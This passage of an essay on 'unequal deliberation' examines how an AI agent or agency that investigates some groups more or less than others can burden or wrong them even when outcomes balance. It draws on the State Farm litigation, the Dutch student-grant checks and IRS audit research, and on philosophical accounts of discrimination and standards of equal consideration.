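The final step would be to repeat the test with every document already open. If the agent makes more mistakes about one group when it chooses what to read, but not when it receives every document, unequal investigation probably caused the extra mistakes. If the decisions stay the same, leaving documents unopened did not affect them.

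## When more investigation is the burden

Unequal deliberation can also mean investigating the disadvantaged group more. An applicant whose references go unread loses the chance to show what is in them, but a homeowner with a leaking roof may complain that her insurer keeps asking her for one more document after it has paid her neighbour. The attention model predicts this extra scrutiny in lemon-dropping markets, where the default is to accept.

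Extra scrutiny can impose several costs, and a person may bear some without the others:

- **Delay:** she waits longer for money, treatment or a home.
- **Paperwork:** she has to find documents, answer questions and chase replies.
- **Intrusion:** a stranger reads her bank statements or looks round her bedroom.
- **Suspicion:** staff treat her as a possible cheat, and she may know it.
- **More chances to find a flaw:** a longer search finds more discrepancies, including harmless ones.

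More investigation can do substantial harm even to honest people. Suppose each document in an honest person's file has a 5% chance of containing a harmless discrepancy, such as two different start dates for the same job. An agent that opens two documents per file will find at least one discrepancy in about 10% of files, and an agent that opens eight will find at least one in about 34%. If an agent rejects everyone whose file it finds a discrepancy in, it will reject a larger share of the group it investigates more, even though both groups are equally honest.

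The amount of work an agent does on a case can't show who is at a disadvantage. Opening four more documents may help a job applicant whom the agent would otherwise reject, but it can only delay, reduce or stop an insurance payment the agent would otherwise make. An investigator needs to know what the agent would have done without the extra work, what it was looking for, and who had to supply the answers.

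### Homeowners' insurance claims

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners in Illinois accuse the insurer State Farm of examining Black customers' claims more closely. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out their allegations. One of them, Riian Wynn, lost part of her roof in a storm in March 2022. Her white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, had similar damage, and both filed claims the same day. Wynn says State Farm asked her for more documents, estimates and inspections, took about three months longer to handle her claim, and covered less of the repairs.

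The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm dealt with 39% of white customers' claims within a month, compared with 30% of Black customers' claims. It asked 46% of white customers and 64% of Black customers for more material after they filed. The survey also found that Black customers more often had three or more interactions with staff, though this difference was less certain statistically. These figures don't measure how many claims State Farm paid, and an insurer could produce all three gaps while paying the same share of both groups' claims.

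The plaintiffs blame software that they say predicts fraud and decides which claims get a closer look. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm objected that they had not specified the tools. In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of their three claims but let one continue, a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she made no finding about what State Farm had done. But the statistics she accepted as sufficient at that stage concerned only waiting times, paperwork and interactions, so in effect she let a case proceed on the theory that unequal handling can itself be a harm. Whether it can also count as adverse treatment is a separate legal question.

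According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge observed in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, and the court had not certified a class or granted any relief.

### Dutch student grants

The evidence from the Netherlands is much firmer. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and for years it looked for recipients who actually lived with them. A program gave each student a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Staff went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check, and an outside firm visited those students' homes. If DUO concluded that a student had broken the rules,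 it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

In *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit traced students through this process, using national statistics on whether they or their parents were born outside Europe. These are the figures for 2014.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
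| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no breach found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, breach found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The program caused part of this imbalance because students with a non-European background more often had the characteristics it scored as risky, such as living near their parents. But the imbalance grew most when staff chose whom to visit. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and said the instructions they were given may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

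The authorities treated the selection itself as unlawful. A district court ruled in October 2024 that DUO had obtained its evidence in one case through indirect discrimination, the Dutch counterpart of disparate impact, and could not use it, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament. The trade magazine Computable reported that the data protection authority also found the use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful. In a separate answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the government said one of the criteria, type of education, had too weak a statistical link to misuse of the grant to be a fair basis for selection.

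The government has since decided to compensate students whom it checked but never penalised. In the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), the education minister accepted that the state was liable. The state will offer €500 each for non-material harm to about 12,000 students who were visited but not penalised. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were penalised, and DUO is also reversing their penalties. The minister cited violations of privacy and data protection law as well as discrimination, so the €500 is not for unequal treatment alone. The offer still shows that a government can regard a check as harmful even when the final decision went in the person's favour.

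### Tax audits in the United States

The third case has the best evidence about why one group gets more checks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. Their two methods, which should give a lower and an upper limit for the true gap, showed that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as other taxpayers to be audited. On the lower estimate, the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

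Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were more likely to face an audit than other claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show how much people underreport whether or not the IRS suspects them. They then simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit while keeping the number of audits the same.

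| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Those who overclaimed the most in credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Those who underreported the most tax in total | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The last two rows assume that the IRS knows in advance what each audit would find, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used predictions instead. Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total unpaid tax reversed the gap. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which led to overclaimed credits, while the claimants hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's main program for selecting these audits targeted overclaimed credits, and Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this choice was an important cause of the gap. It was not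 the only cause, because the actual gap was larger than the differences in overclaiming would imply.

The study measured whom the IRS chose to audit, not whether auditors treated Black taxpayers differently once an audit began. It is also not a legal ruling. Elzayn and colleagues think disparate treatment is unlikely because selection is largely automated and the IRS does not know taxpayers' race.

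### What carries over to an AI agent

In these examples, software reportedly helped to score cases or sort them for checking, and people did much of the investigating. An AI agent does both, and decides how much to investigate as it works. If it finds one discrepancy, it may search for another, so a small suspicion could grow into a long investigation. None of the three examples shows whether agents do this more to some groups than to others.

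The cause may also differ. Extra scrutiny, as defined here, must be caused by a signal of group membership. The IRS's selection does not qualify, because identical returns would have the same chance of an audit whatever the taxpayers' race. Nor does the Dutch risk score, which used no information about ethnic background, though what influenced the Dutch staff is unknown. An AI agent can usually read a person's name, and testers can use matched sets to find out whether the name makes it investigate more.

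The burdens carry over more directly to AI agents, since a request for documents takes the same work to answer whether a clerk or an agent sends it. The tax study also suggests that an agent's instructions can matter as much as its reaction to names. An agent that looks for wrongly claimed children will investigate different people from one that looks for hidden business income, even if names have no effect on it. Both agents would pass a matched-set test, so an auditor would also have to compare how much each agent investigates real applicants from each group.

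### Do honest people lose anything?

An insurer or a tax office might reply that honest people lose nothing by being checked, since a check will confirm a valid claim, and that everyone benefits when fraud is rarer.

For many checks this is false. The IRS conducts about two-thirds of its audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit before it pays the refund, so a low-income family may wait months for money it is owed. Most of these audits are done by letter. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the item, so someone entitled to the credit can lose it by misunderstanding a letter or failing to find a document. Elzayn and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that audits discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. In *Huskey*, the plaintiffs say that rainwater damaged their homes further while they waited.

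The reply is more convincing when the person never notices the check. Suppose an agent spends two extra seconds reading public records about an applicant, finds nothing and approves her. She has had no noticeable delay and filled in no forms. She may object to the suspicion or to a stranger's interest in her life, but she has lost nothing else. Her group still faces a higher risk of false accusations. If 2% of checks on honest people wrongly find a problem, checking a group twice as often doubles the number of false accusations against its honest members.

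Reducing fraud is a good reason to check some people, but it doesn't explain why one group should bear more of the burden. An agency with no evidence of a difference between groups could spread the burden by choosing people at random. If it does have such evidence, it has a better case for unequal checks, unless that evidence came from unequal checking.

### Finding more by looking more

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 10% of each group break a rule. An agency checks 200 randomly chosen people in the first group and 400 in the second, and it catches every rule-breaker it checks.

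| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who break the rule | 100 | 100 |
| People checked | 200 | 400 |
| Breaches found | 20 | 40 |
| Rule-breakers who escape | 80 | 60 |
| Honest people checked | 180 | 360 |

The agency's records now contain twice as many breaches by the second group, although the two groups behave identically. If it divides the next 600 checks in proportion to the breaches it found, it will again check 200 people in the first group and 400 in the second. The imbalance will continue indefinitely, and each year's results will seem to justify it. If the agency shifts checks towards the second group more than proportionally, the gap will grow. The plaintiffs in *Huskey* allege this kind of cycle in fraud detection.

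In this example, the agency could discover its mistake by dividing breaches by checks, which gives 10% for both groups. With real data, this calculation can be harder to interpret. Algorithm Audit describes a "magnifying-glass effect" in the Dutch checks, and says excessive checking accounts for much of the higher number of recorded breaches among students with a non-European background. But a rough calculation from its figures suggests that about 60% of visits to these students found a breach, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. They received visits about 6 times as often as other students but had recorded breaches about 22 times as often, so the number of visits cannot fully explain the difference.

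The students with a non-European background may have broken the rule more often. Staff may also have been better at spotting likely breaches in this group, or inspectors may have been quicker to decide against its members. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether the groups actually broke the rule at different rates, partly because the random sample of students was too small. It also could not examine whether the visits were biased.

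A large random sample avoids much of this problem, which is why the IRS's random audits were so useful to Elzayn and colleagues. A company could similarly require an AI agent to open every document and run every search in a random sample of cases. Comparing the groups in that sample would show whether the agent usually finds more problems in one group because that group has more, or because the agent looks harder there. People would still need to judge what counts as a problem, since an agent that reads the same documents for everyone can interpret the same discrepancy as a typing error in one file and a lie in another.

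## Whether unequal deliberation wrongs anyone when decisions balance

In the cases of extra scrutiny, people waited for money or had inspectors in their homes, so it is fairly easy to say what they lost. An applicant whose references stay unopened may never find out. If her group also gets its full share of the jobs, the results will give her nothing to complain about. The argument that someone has still wronged her starts from three premises:

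1. How a decision-maker considers a person's case is part of how it treats that person.
2. Treating someone worse than others because of a protected trait is discrimination.
3. Giving someone's case less consideration, or extra scrutiny, is a way of treating that person worse.
4. Unequal deliberation can therefore be discrimination, whatever the totals show.

The first premise fits how people usually talk about teachers and doctors. A teacher who reads one pupil's essay closely and skims another's has treated the two pupils differently, even if both get a B. The premise is strongest for investigation, since opening a file or asking a question is something a decision-maker does with a person's case. It is weaker for reasoning, because a stranger's passing thought about someone is not normally a way of treating that person. An agent's reasoning about an applicant falls between investigation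 and a passing thought, since the agent produces it only to deal with the application.

For the second premise, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, defines discrimination in a way that leaves open whether it is always wrong. A decision-maker discriminates against someone if it treats her differently from another person, the difference disadvantages her (or the decision-maker believes it does), and the two people's membership of different socially salient groups suitably explains the difference. A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life, as race and sex do. The disadvantage is relative to the other person, so a charity that spends most of its money on White, middle-aged Protestant men discriminates against everyone else, even if they get something too.

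Lippert-Rasmussen also describes "cognitive discrimination", in which someone forms less favourable beliefs about one group than another from the same evidence. Unequal investigation happens earlier, when the evidence is gathered. An employer could weigh all its evidence fairly and still have collected less of it about one group.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Reading less of someone's file clearly disadvantages her if the unread part would have helped her, but this is much less clear if the unread part would have changed nothing.

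### What equal totals can hide

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 30 in each group are qualified for the job. A company accepts 30 from each. Its agent reviews the first group carefully, and 27 of the people it accepts are qualified. It picks 30 people from the second group at random, without reading any files, so about 9 of them will be qualified.

| | Careful review | Random choice |
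|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Qualified people accepted | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Qualified people wrongly rejected | 10% | 70% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 4% | 30% |

The selection rates match exactly. Chance is very unlikely to offset the second group's disadvantage, since a random choice of 30 will nearly always include between 5 and 13 qualified people.

A qualified applicant in the second group has a 30% chance of getting the job, compared with 90% in the first. An unqualified applicant in the second group benefits, because her chance is also 30%, compared with 4% in the first. The totals balance only because these effects cancel out, which does not help a qualified applicant who loses her place to someone else from her own group.

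The damage may also continue after hiring. About 21 of the 30 people hired from the second group will struggle in the job, compared with 3 from the first. A manager who sees this may conclude that the second group is less able, although its applicants were just as good.

Choosing completely at random is an extreme case, but a hurried reading would do less damage of the same kind. Group totals also hid most of the inconsistent answers that Pan and colleagues found in real models.

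One can object to this example without accepting the strong form of the claim, because the decisions themselves are unequal even though the selection rates do not show it.

### When every decision would be the same

The case is harder when swapping the names would not change any decision. Suppose an agent screens applicants for a job that requires a forklift licence. One applicant states on her first page that she has no licence, and the agent rejects her without reading further. If her name had signalled another group, the agent would have read her references and work samples, then rejected her for the same reason. Every applicant's name determines whether the agent reads the full application or only the first page, but the first page always turns out to be enough to decide.

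She bears none of the burdens of extra scrutiny, and may even have received her answer sooner.

She does have a thinner record. If she appeals, the reviewer will find notes on only one page of her application. If the company later searches its notes for someone to fill a job that needs no licence, it will find the applicants whose work samples the agent described, but not her.

Her result is also more fragile. If the company dropped the licence requirement halfway through, her references would matter, and the agent would not have read them. Even without such a change, identical decisions in one batch are weak evidence that the shortcut is safe. A shortcut that goes wrong for one applicant in 50 will produce no mistakes in about two-thirds of batches of 20.

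Burdens, thin records and fragile results are all harms or risks of harm, so someone who holds the weak form can object to them too. To see whether anything else is wrong, suppose there are no appeals, the company deletes all its notes, the requirements never change and the applicant never learns what happened. The only thing left to object to is that the agent made less effort to find out about her because of her race.

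Few real systems are like this, so a company could rarely use this version of the case as a defence. But it is the version on which the main philosophical accounts of discrimination disagree.

### No harm, no wrong

One response is that the agent has wronged nobody, because nobody is worse off. The philosophy paper *Harmless Discrimination* quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's view that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in a suitable alternative without it. On this view, nothing is wrong in the forklift case once the burdens and risks are gone.

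The example of 27 against 9 is easier for this view, but not entirely simple. Compared with a careful review, the random choice leaves 18 qualified people without a job and gives 18 unqualified people one. If we simply add up the gains and losses, they may cancel out, as the selection rates did. But Lippert-Rasmussen's own version gives extra weight to people who are badly off and to what people deserve, and desert may favour the qualified applicants.

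*Harmless Discrimination* tries to refute the harm-based view with cases in which discrimination seems wrong but hurts nobody. In one, Helen, a Cambridge admissions officer, rejects dark-skinned applicants because she dislikes being around them. She uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford, and the applicants don't mind which university they attend. In another, an employee votes against hiring a woman because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

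The vote resembles the forklift case, since the result is the same either way. But the voter acts against the applicant, whereas the agent just reads less. The paper divides each of its cases into two parts, faulty deliberation and a discriminatory action that follows from it, and the forklift case may seem to lack the second. The best reply is that leaving a reference unopened is a choice about how to handle her application, and the agent chose differently for other people. This reply is weaker if the agent read the same documents for everyone and only wrote a shorter chain of reasoning about her.

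Someone who believes that only harm matters could respond that a small act can contribute to a large and harmful practice. This is a serious concern when thousands of companies use the same model, but it can't explain what is wrong in a case with no harmful effects. Another response is to count an affront to dignity as a harm, even if the victim neither knows nor cares about it. *Harmless Discrimination* argues that this stretches the idea of harm to include almost everything that rival theories say. The two sides would then agree that the applicant has a complaint, and disagree mainly about whether to call it a harm.

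The most direct response is to accept that Helen and the voter have bad characters but deny that they act wrongly. Thomsen raises a similar challenge to accounts based on disrespect: disrespect may be evidence of a person's character and how much blame she deserves without making her act wrong. In reply, *Harmless Discrimination* argues that motives affect whether other acts are permissible. Suppose someone will kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office. The threat could justify the robbery, but not if she ignores it and robs the post office for the thrill.

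People who think that only effects matter may reject this judgement too. The examples make the harm-based view harder to accept but do not prove it false. They also all involve people with racist motives, so they support a claim about software less directly.

### Respect for the person behind the file

Respect-based accounts focus on how the decision-maker regarded the person. Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone's standing as a person, which includes being equal to others and autonomous.

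Eidelson later argued, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, that respecting people's autonomy when judging them requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of their choices, where it is relevant and reasonably available. People partly make themselves who they are through those choices. Ignoring the evidence is like judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. One of his examples is an employer who rejects an applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence that the applicant has changed.

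References and work samples are evidence of a person's choices, and they are readily available when attached to an application. So an agent that doesn't open them because of the applicant's name will often fail Eidelson's test. Whether the agent in the forklift case fails depends on what counts as relevant. If evidence is relevant only when it could affect this decision, the references were irrelevant, because nothing in them could replace the licence. If evidence is relevant whenever it bears on how good a worker she would be, the agent ignored relevant evidence about her. The first reading is more natural if the agent only checks for the licence, and the second is more natural if it also rates or describes each applicant.

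This requirement is not comparative, so an agent that stops reading every application at page one fails every applicant in the same way. The requirement explains what a neglected applicant was denied, but not why it is worse to neglect applicants of only one race. Eidelson's account has to rely on its other part, respect for people as equals, to explain that.

Eidelson also does not think that noticing a person's race is disrespectful in itself. On his account, respect sometimes requires learning more about a person, but never ignoring true and relevant facts about her. The fault in the forklift case would be focusing on her race and neglecting the rest of her file.

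Lippert-Rasmussen has defined treating someone as an individual more broadly. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen quote his condition that the treatment be "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to the decision-maker. They count him among the philosophers who say people have a right to such treatment, or at least ought to receive it. But the relevant information can include group statistics, and he has argued elsewhere that relying on them is not objectionable in itself. On his definition, an agent that skips a relevant reference fails to treat the applicant as an individual. His harm-based account still implies, however, that this does not wrong her if it makes her no worse off.

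Eidelson objects that this definition turns a particular complaint about disrespect into a "general requirement of epistemic conscientiousness", roughly a duty to examine the facts carefully before deciding. The objection is strong here because a lazy agent that skims every file also breaks that duty, and nobody would call that discrimination.

In Munch and Knudsen's main example, Parker, the head of admissions at a college, looks briefly at Muhammad's CV and discards it because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. They argue that Parker should have recognized Muhammad as an agent, someone who acts on his own beliefs, desires and intentions, and that part of the fault lies in how Parker perceives him. Parker could therefore wrong Muhammad even if the college would have rejected him anyway, although Munch and Knudsen do not discuss that version of the case.

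### Whether software can disrespect anyone

A language model may have no attitudes towards anybody, so an employer could argue that its agent feels no contempt for Black applicants and therefore cannot disrespect them. This argument becomes stronger if Thomsen's challenge succeeds, because disrespect would then be relevant only to character and blame, and it is doubtful that software has a character.

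In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans any of them, whatever the attitudes of the person drawing the distinctions. To demean someone is to express, from a position of power over her, that she is less worthy of concern and respect than others. What an act expresses depends on its social meaning, so an employer can demean people without intending to.

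An employer clearly has power over applicants, but the meaning of a shorter reading is harder to settle. Asking only Black homeowners for receipts suggests that they are dishonest, and they may well recognise this if they talk to their neighbours. An agent that quietly opens two fewer files may express nothing to anyone, though secret treatment can still be demeaning. If a company's code contained an instruction to read one page for Black applicants and ten for White ones, most people who discovered it years later would find it demeaning. A slight tendency hidden in a model's billions of parameters is much less like a statement. Hellman's account therefore supports complaints about extra scrutiny and explicit rules more than complaints about a hidden statistical tendency.

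In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau also allows that discrimination can occur without hostility. She thinks discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, denying them "deliberative freedom" or leaving them without basic goods, the things a person needs to be an equal in her society. Two of her examples of subordination involve no malice. Some firefighters' promotion tests use situations that White candidates are more likely to have met before, and many restaurants stock no uniforms for pregnant staff. Such practices meet one group's needs but overlook another's, and stereotypes make the result seem natural. An agent that regularly missed information in one group's applications could have the same effect.

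Moreau adds that subordinated groups often lack the power to make others listen and take them seriously, citing actresses who complained of sexual harassment for years before anyone believed them. Reading only one page of someone's application is a little like refusing to listen to that person.

Moreau lists lesser consideration as one feature of subordination and describes it as "always unjustified". She uses the term for a pattern across many areas of life in which people with a certain trait receive less respect and others give their interests less priority. An agent's reading habits count as lesser consideration only if they belong to such a pattern, so her claim does not directly support the third premise. If a group already faces such a pattern, Moreau could object to the forklift case even without harmful effects, because she thinks discrimination can be an instance of lesser consideration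 as well as a cause of it.

Deliberative freedom is roughly a person's freedom to plan her own life without working around other people's assumptions about traits such as her race or sex. The term does not refer to how long the decision-maker deliberates. If applicants learned that agents stopped reading early when they saw certain names, some would squeeze everything onto the first page or apply under their initials. They would have lost some of this freedom even if the agents' decisions never changed.

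Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* that even prejudice can consist entirely of which information comes easily to mind, without any explicit belief or feeling about a group. On her account, someone is prejudiced against a group when the pattern of what stands out to them is unduly organised around that group. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, a summary of an interview with her, connects this account with how search engines order information.

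An agent that searches for one applicant's former employer and another's arrest record fits Munton's description of prejudice well, if the applicants' names cause the difference. So does the agent in the forklift case, because her account concerns what a decision-maker notices rather than what it decides. But a person whose prejudice never affects how she treats people may wrong nobody, so showing that an agent is prejudiced does not show that it wronged anyone. The argument still needs its first premise, that considering someone's case is part of treating her.

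The company behind the agent can also have attitudes that matter. It chose to let the agent decide how much to read, and it can check the logs. If it discovers that the agent reads less about Black applicants and does nothing, it has accepted this as a way to treat them. A complaint of disrespect against the company is much weaker for the period before it could reasonably have known, and critics would then have to rely on the social meaning of the practice or on the harm it does.

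### Nobody has a claim to a fixed amount of thought

An employer could also reply that it has no duty to read any particular number of pages. It could have read one page of every application, or drawn lots, and no applicant would have had a right to a closer reading.

The applicant can accept all of this, because her complaint is about why she got less than other people. *Harmless Discrimination* describes a racist millionaire who gives money to people picked at random from the phone book but discards any name he dislikes. Nobody has a right to his money, yet he discriminates against the people he rejects because of their race.

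Money, however, is worth having, whereas a longer reading that can't change the decision may be worth nothing to the applicant. The third premise depends on whether the longer reading has any value of its own. If a judge slept while Black defendants gave evidence but stayed awake for White ones, most people would say that the judge wronged the Black defendants, even if by luck all the verdicts were correct. This suggests that a hearing matters for more than its result.

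But defendants have a right to a hearing, while job applicants generally have no comparable right to have their applications read. The example therefore best supports the third premise where people are entitled to have their case considered, as applicants for public benefits often are. In private hiring, the premise has to rest on the idea that paying more attention to applicants of one race treats them as more worth knowing about. That idea is plausible, but a critic who values attention only for its results has no strong reason to accept it.

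An employer can also satisfy a purely comparative complaint by reading only one page of everyone's application, which takes something away from one group and gives nothing to the other. Eidelson's requirement rules this out where the other pages hold relevant evidence about people's choices. An applicant therefore has the strongest case if she can complain both that the agent ignored evidence it should have read and that it did so because of her race. Neither complaint implies that every file needs the same effort, since some take longer to understand.

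### Random differences

An agent may open an applicant's references in one run but not in the next. If every such difference in effort were discrimination, any system that varied this way would discriminate constantly.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids this because it requires that group membership suitably explain the difference. He illustrates the condition with an imaginary world in which no man lives past 70 and no woman dies before 1,000. Doctors there give scarce life-saving treatment to men because any woman will have centuries more life than any man. This always puts women at a disadvantage, but he does not regard it as sex discrimination, since the doctors attach no importance to sex itself. Similarly, on his definition, an agent that spends longer on files with more attachments does not discriminate merely because one group submits more of them.

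The case is harder when an agent is sensitive to any change in its input. Suppose that replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" makes it stop early in some files, but that replacing "Emily" with "Anne" does so just as often. An applicant called Lakisha may be right that the agent would have read her references if she had been called Emily, but she would be wrong to blame her race. Hellman discusses a school or employer that turns someone away because her name begins with A, and considers this wrong but not wrongful discrimination. Lakisha's complaint is similar. She can call the agent arbitrary, but she has no more reason to complain than an applicant called Anne does.

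Real agents may combine a group effect with a lot of random variation. Suppose an agent opens the references in 60% of files under White names and 40% under Black names. Out of every 100 Black applicants, 60 will have their references ignored. If a Black name only ever makes the agent less likely to open them, about 20 of those 60 would have had their references opened under a White name. Nobody can tell which 20. But all 100 had a lower chance of having their references opened because of their race, including the 40 whose references the agent did open.

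## What equal consideration would require

The employer in this example could close the gap in several ways. It could make the agent open every applicant's references, let it open them only when it is unsure, or have it do extra work on Black applicants if it makes more mistakes about them. These responses rest on different standards of equal consideration:

1. Equal effort: the agent does the same work on every case, such as opening the same documents with the same reasoning budget. A log in which it opened five documents for one applicant and two for another shows a breach.
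2. The same stopping rule: the agent investigates until it meets a condition that is the same for everyone, such as being 90% sure of its verdict. It breaches this standard if it stops at 70% for one applicant but continues at 70% for another. To detect this, an investigator could interrupt the agent after each step, make it answer, and estimate from many runs how sure it was.
3. Equal accuracy: the agent does whatever work it needs to be right equally often about each group. A difference in error rates that chance can't explain shows a breach, though employers can seldom measure these rates.
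4. Group-neutral effort: the agent does the same work, on average over repeated runs, when only the signal of group membership changes. Testers can detect a breach with a matched set.

Of the four standards, group-neutral effort is closest to the working definition of unequal deliberation because it concerns the effects of the group signal. An agent can breach any of the other three even if an applicant's name has no effect on its work.

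### Where the standards conflict

Suppose half the people in each of two groups are qualified. An agent can look at pieces of evidence (signals) about each person. Each signal is right 80% of the time for the first group but only 70% for the second, whose members have thinner records. The signals are independent, so one being wrong doesn't make another more likely to be wrong.

With one signal per person, the agent judges 80% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second. A second signal doesn't improve its accuracy on the second group, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. With three signals and a majority vote, its accuracy on that group rises to 78.4%, which is the chance that all three signals are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%).

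| What the agent does | Signals, first group | Signals, second group | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal for everyone | 1 | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Three signals for everyone | 3 | 3 | 90% | 78% |
| More signals for the second group | 1 | 3 | 80% | 78% |
| Stops when at least 75% sure | 1 | 3.4 on average | 80% | 84% |

In this case, the agent cannot put equal effort into both groups and also be equally accurate about them. If it looks at the same number of signals for everyone, it will be right less often about the second group, whatever that number is.

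Using the same stopping rule for both groups equalizes neither effort nor accuracy. Suppose an agent stops once it is at least 75% sure. One signal is enough for a member of the first group, but it makes the agent only 70% sure about a member of the second, so the agent looks at another. If the two signals agree, it is 84% sure and stops. If they disagree, it is back to 50% and must continue. On average, the agent does more than three times as much work for the second group. Its decisions about that group are also more accurate, because its certainty jumps from 70% to 84%, past the 75% threshold.

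Group-neutral effort conflicts with the other standards when the agent can tell only from an applicant's group that the evidence is weaker. If the file itself shows the weakness, for example through a short work history, the agent can look at three signals for anyone with a short history, in either group, and changing the name would not change its effort. But suppose a skills test predicts performance less well for the second group, and the results look the same on paper. The agent can then equalise accuracy only by letting the applicant's group affect how much it investigates. Even if it applies the same stopping rule to everyone, an agent that knows about the test's weakness will breach group-neutral effort, because a second-group name will make it less sure and lead it to investigate further.

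Equal accuracy can also mean several things. Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* that, in theory, stopping at the same level of certainty for everyone equalises the overall error rate if the program's estimates of its certainty are correct and it can stop exactly at that level. It doesn't equalise the false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom the program judges to be qualified) if the groups have different shares of qualified people. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified, and a company wants to hold the false-positive rate at 30% for both. Under the paper's formula, which counts partial confidence in an unqualified person as a partial mistake, the program should stop when it is 76% sure about someone in the first group and 86% sure about someone in the second. The second group has fewer unqualified people, so each mistake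 about them raises the rate by more. The company must therefore choose between using the same stopping rule for both groups and equalising their false-positive rates.

### The case for unequal effort

The main argument for unequal effort is that some people are harder to judge through no fault of their own. Bakker and colleagues describe a hiring manager who reads résumés from people with familiar schools and employers, and from equally good people with unfamiliar ones. A manager who spends the same time on everyone will make more mistakes about the unfamiliar applicants. Bakker and colleagues argue that the decision-maker, not the applicant, should bear this "burden of uncertainty".

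Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compare this to a hospital, where doctors order tests until they are sure enough of a diagnosis. A fair hospital aims for diagnoses of similar quality, not the same number of tests for every patient. The researchers tested the idea on four existing datasets, which covered poverty in 70,305 Mexican households, the incomes of about 49,000 adults, 1,000 credit applications and the heart health of 906 people. A program looked up facts about each person, with a limit on the average number it could use. In one version, the researchers set a different allowance for each group. In another, the program continued with each person until it was sure enough or ran out of useful facts.

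An earlier method equalises error rates by making some decisions about the easier group at random, which makes decisions worse for that group without improving them for the other. When information was limited, adjusting effort to the group or to the individual generally produced lower error rates than randomising, and adjusting it to the individual usually worked better. But on the income data, where the groups were White and non-White people, no way of dividing the information between groups could equalise both false positives and false negatives, because extra effort can't make up for evidence that is too weak even when the program has all of it.

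Bakker and colleagues later applied a single certainty threshold to the household data, without giving the program anyone's group membership. The program looked up more facts about rural households, which were harder to classify. At a given level of accuracy, it had smaller gaps in error rates than a program that gave everyone the same allowance. The method worked less well with a strict threshold, because the program ran out of useful facts about more people before reaching it.

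*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) studies a lender that pays for both investigations and loans from one budget. In the paper's example, the lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and investigating an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to each has an expected social value of $750. The other eight have no formal credit history. Loans to half of them would produce $1,000 of value each and loans to the other half would produce nothing, but the lender can't tell which applicants are in which half without investigating.

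If the lender investigates nobody, it lends to the five with full histories, for a value of $3,750. If it investigates the other eight, it spends $400 and can expect to find four good borrowers, whose loans use up the remaining $1,600 and produce $4,000. Equal effort, which means investigating all 13, is the worst of the three choices. It would cost $650, including $250 to learn nothing new about the first five, and leave enough for only three loans, worth $3,000.

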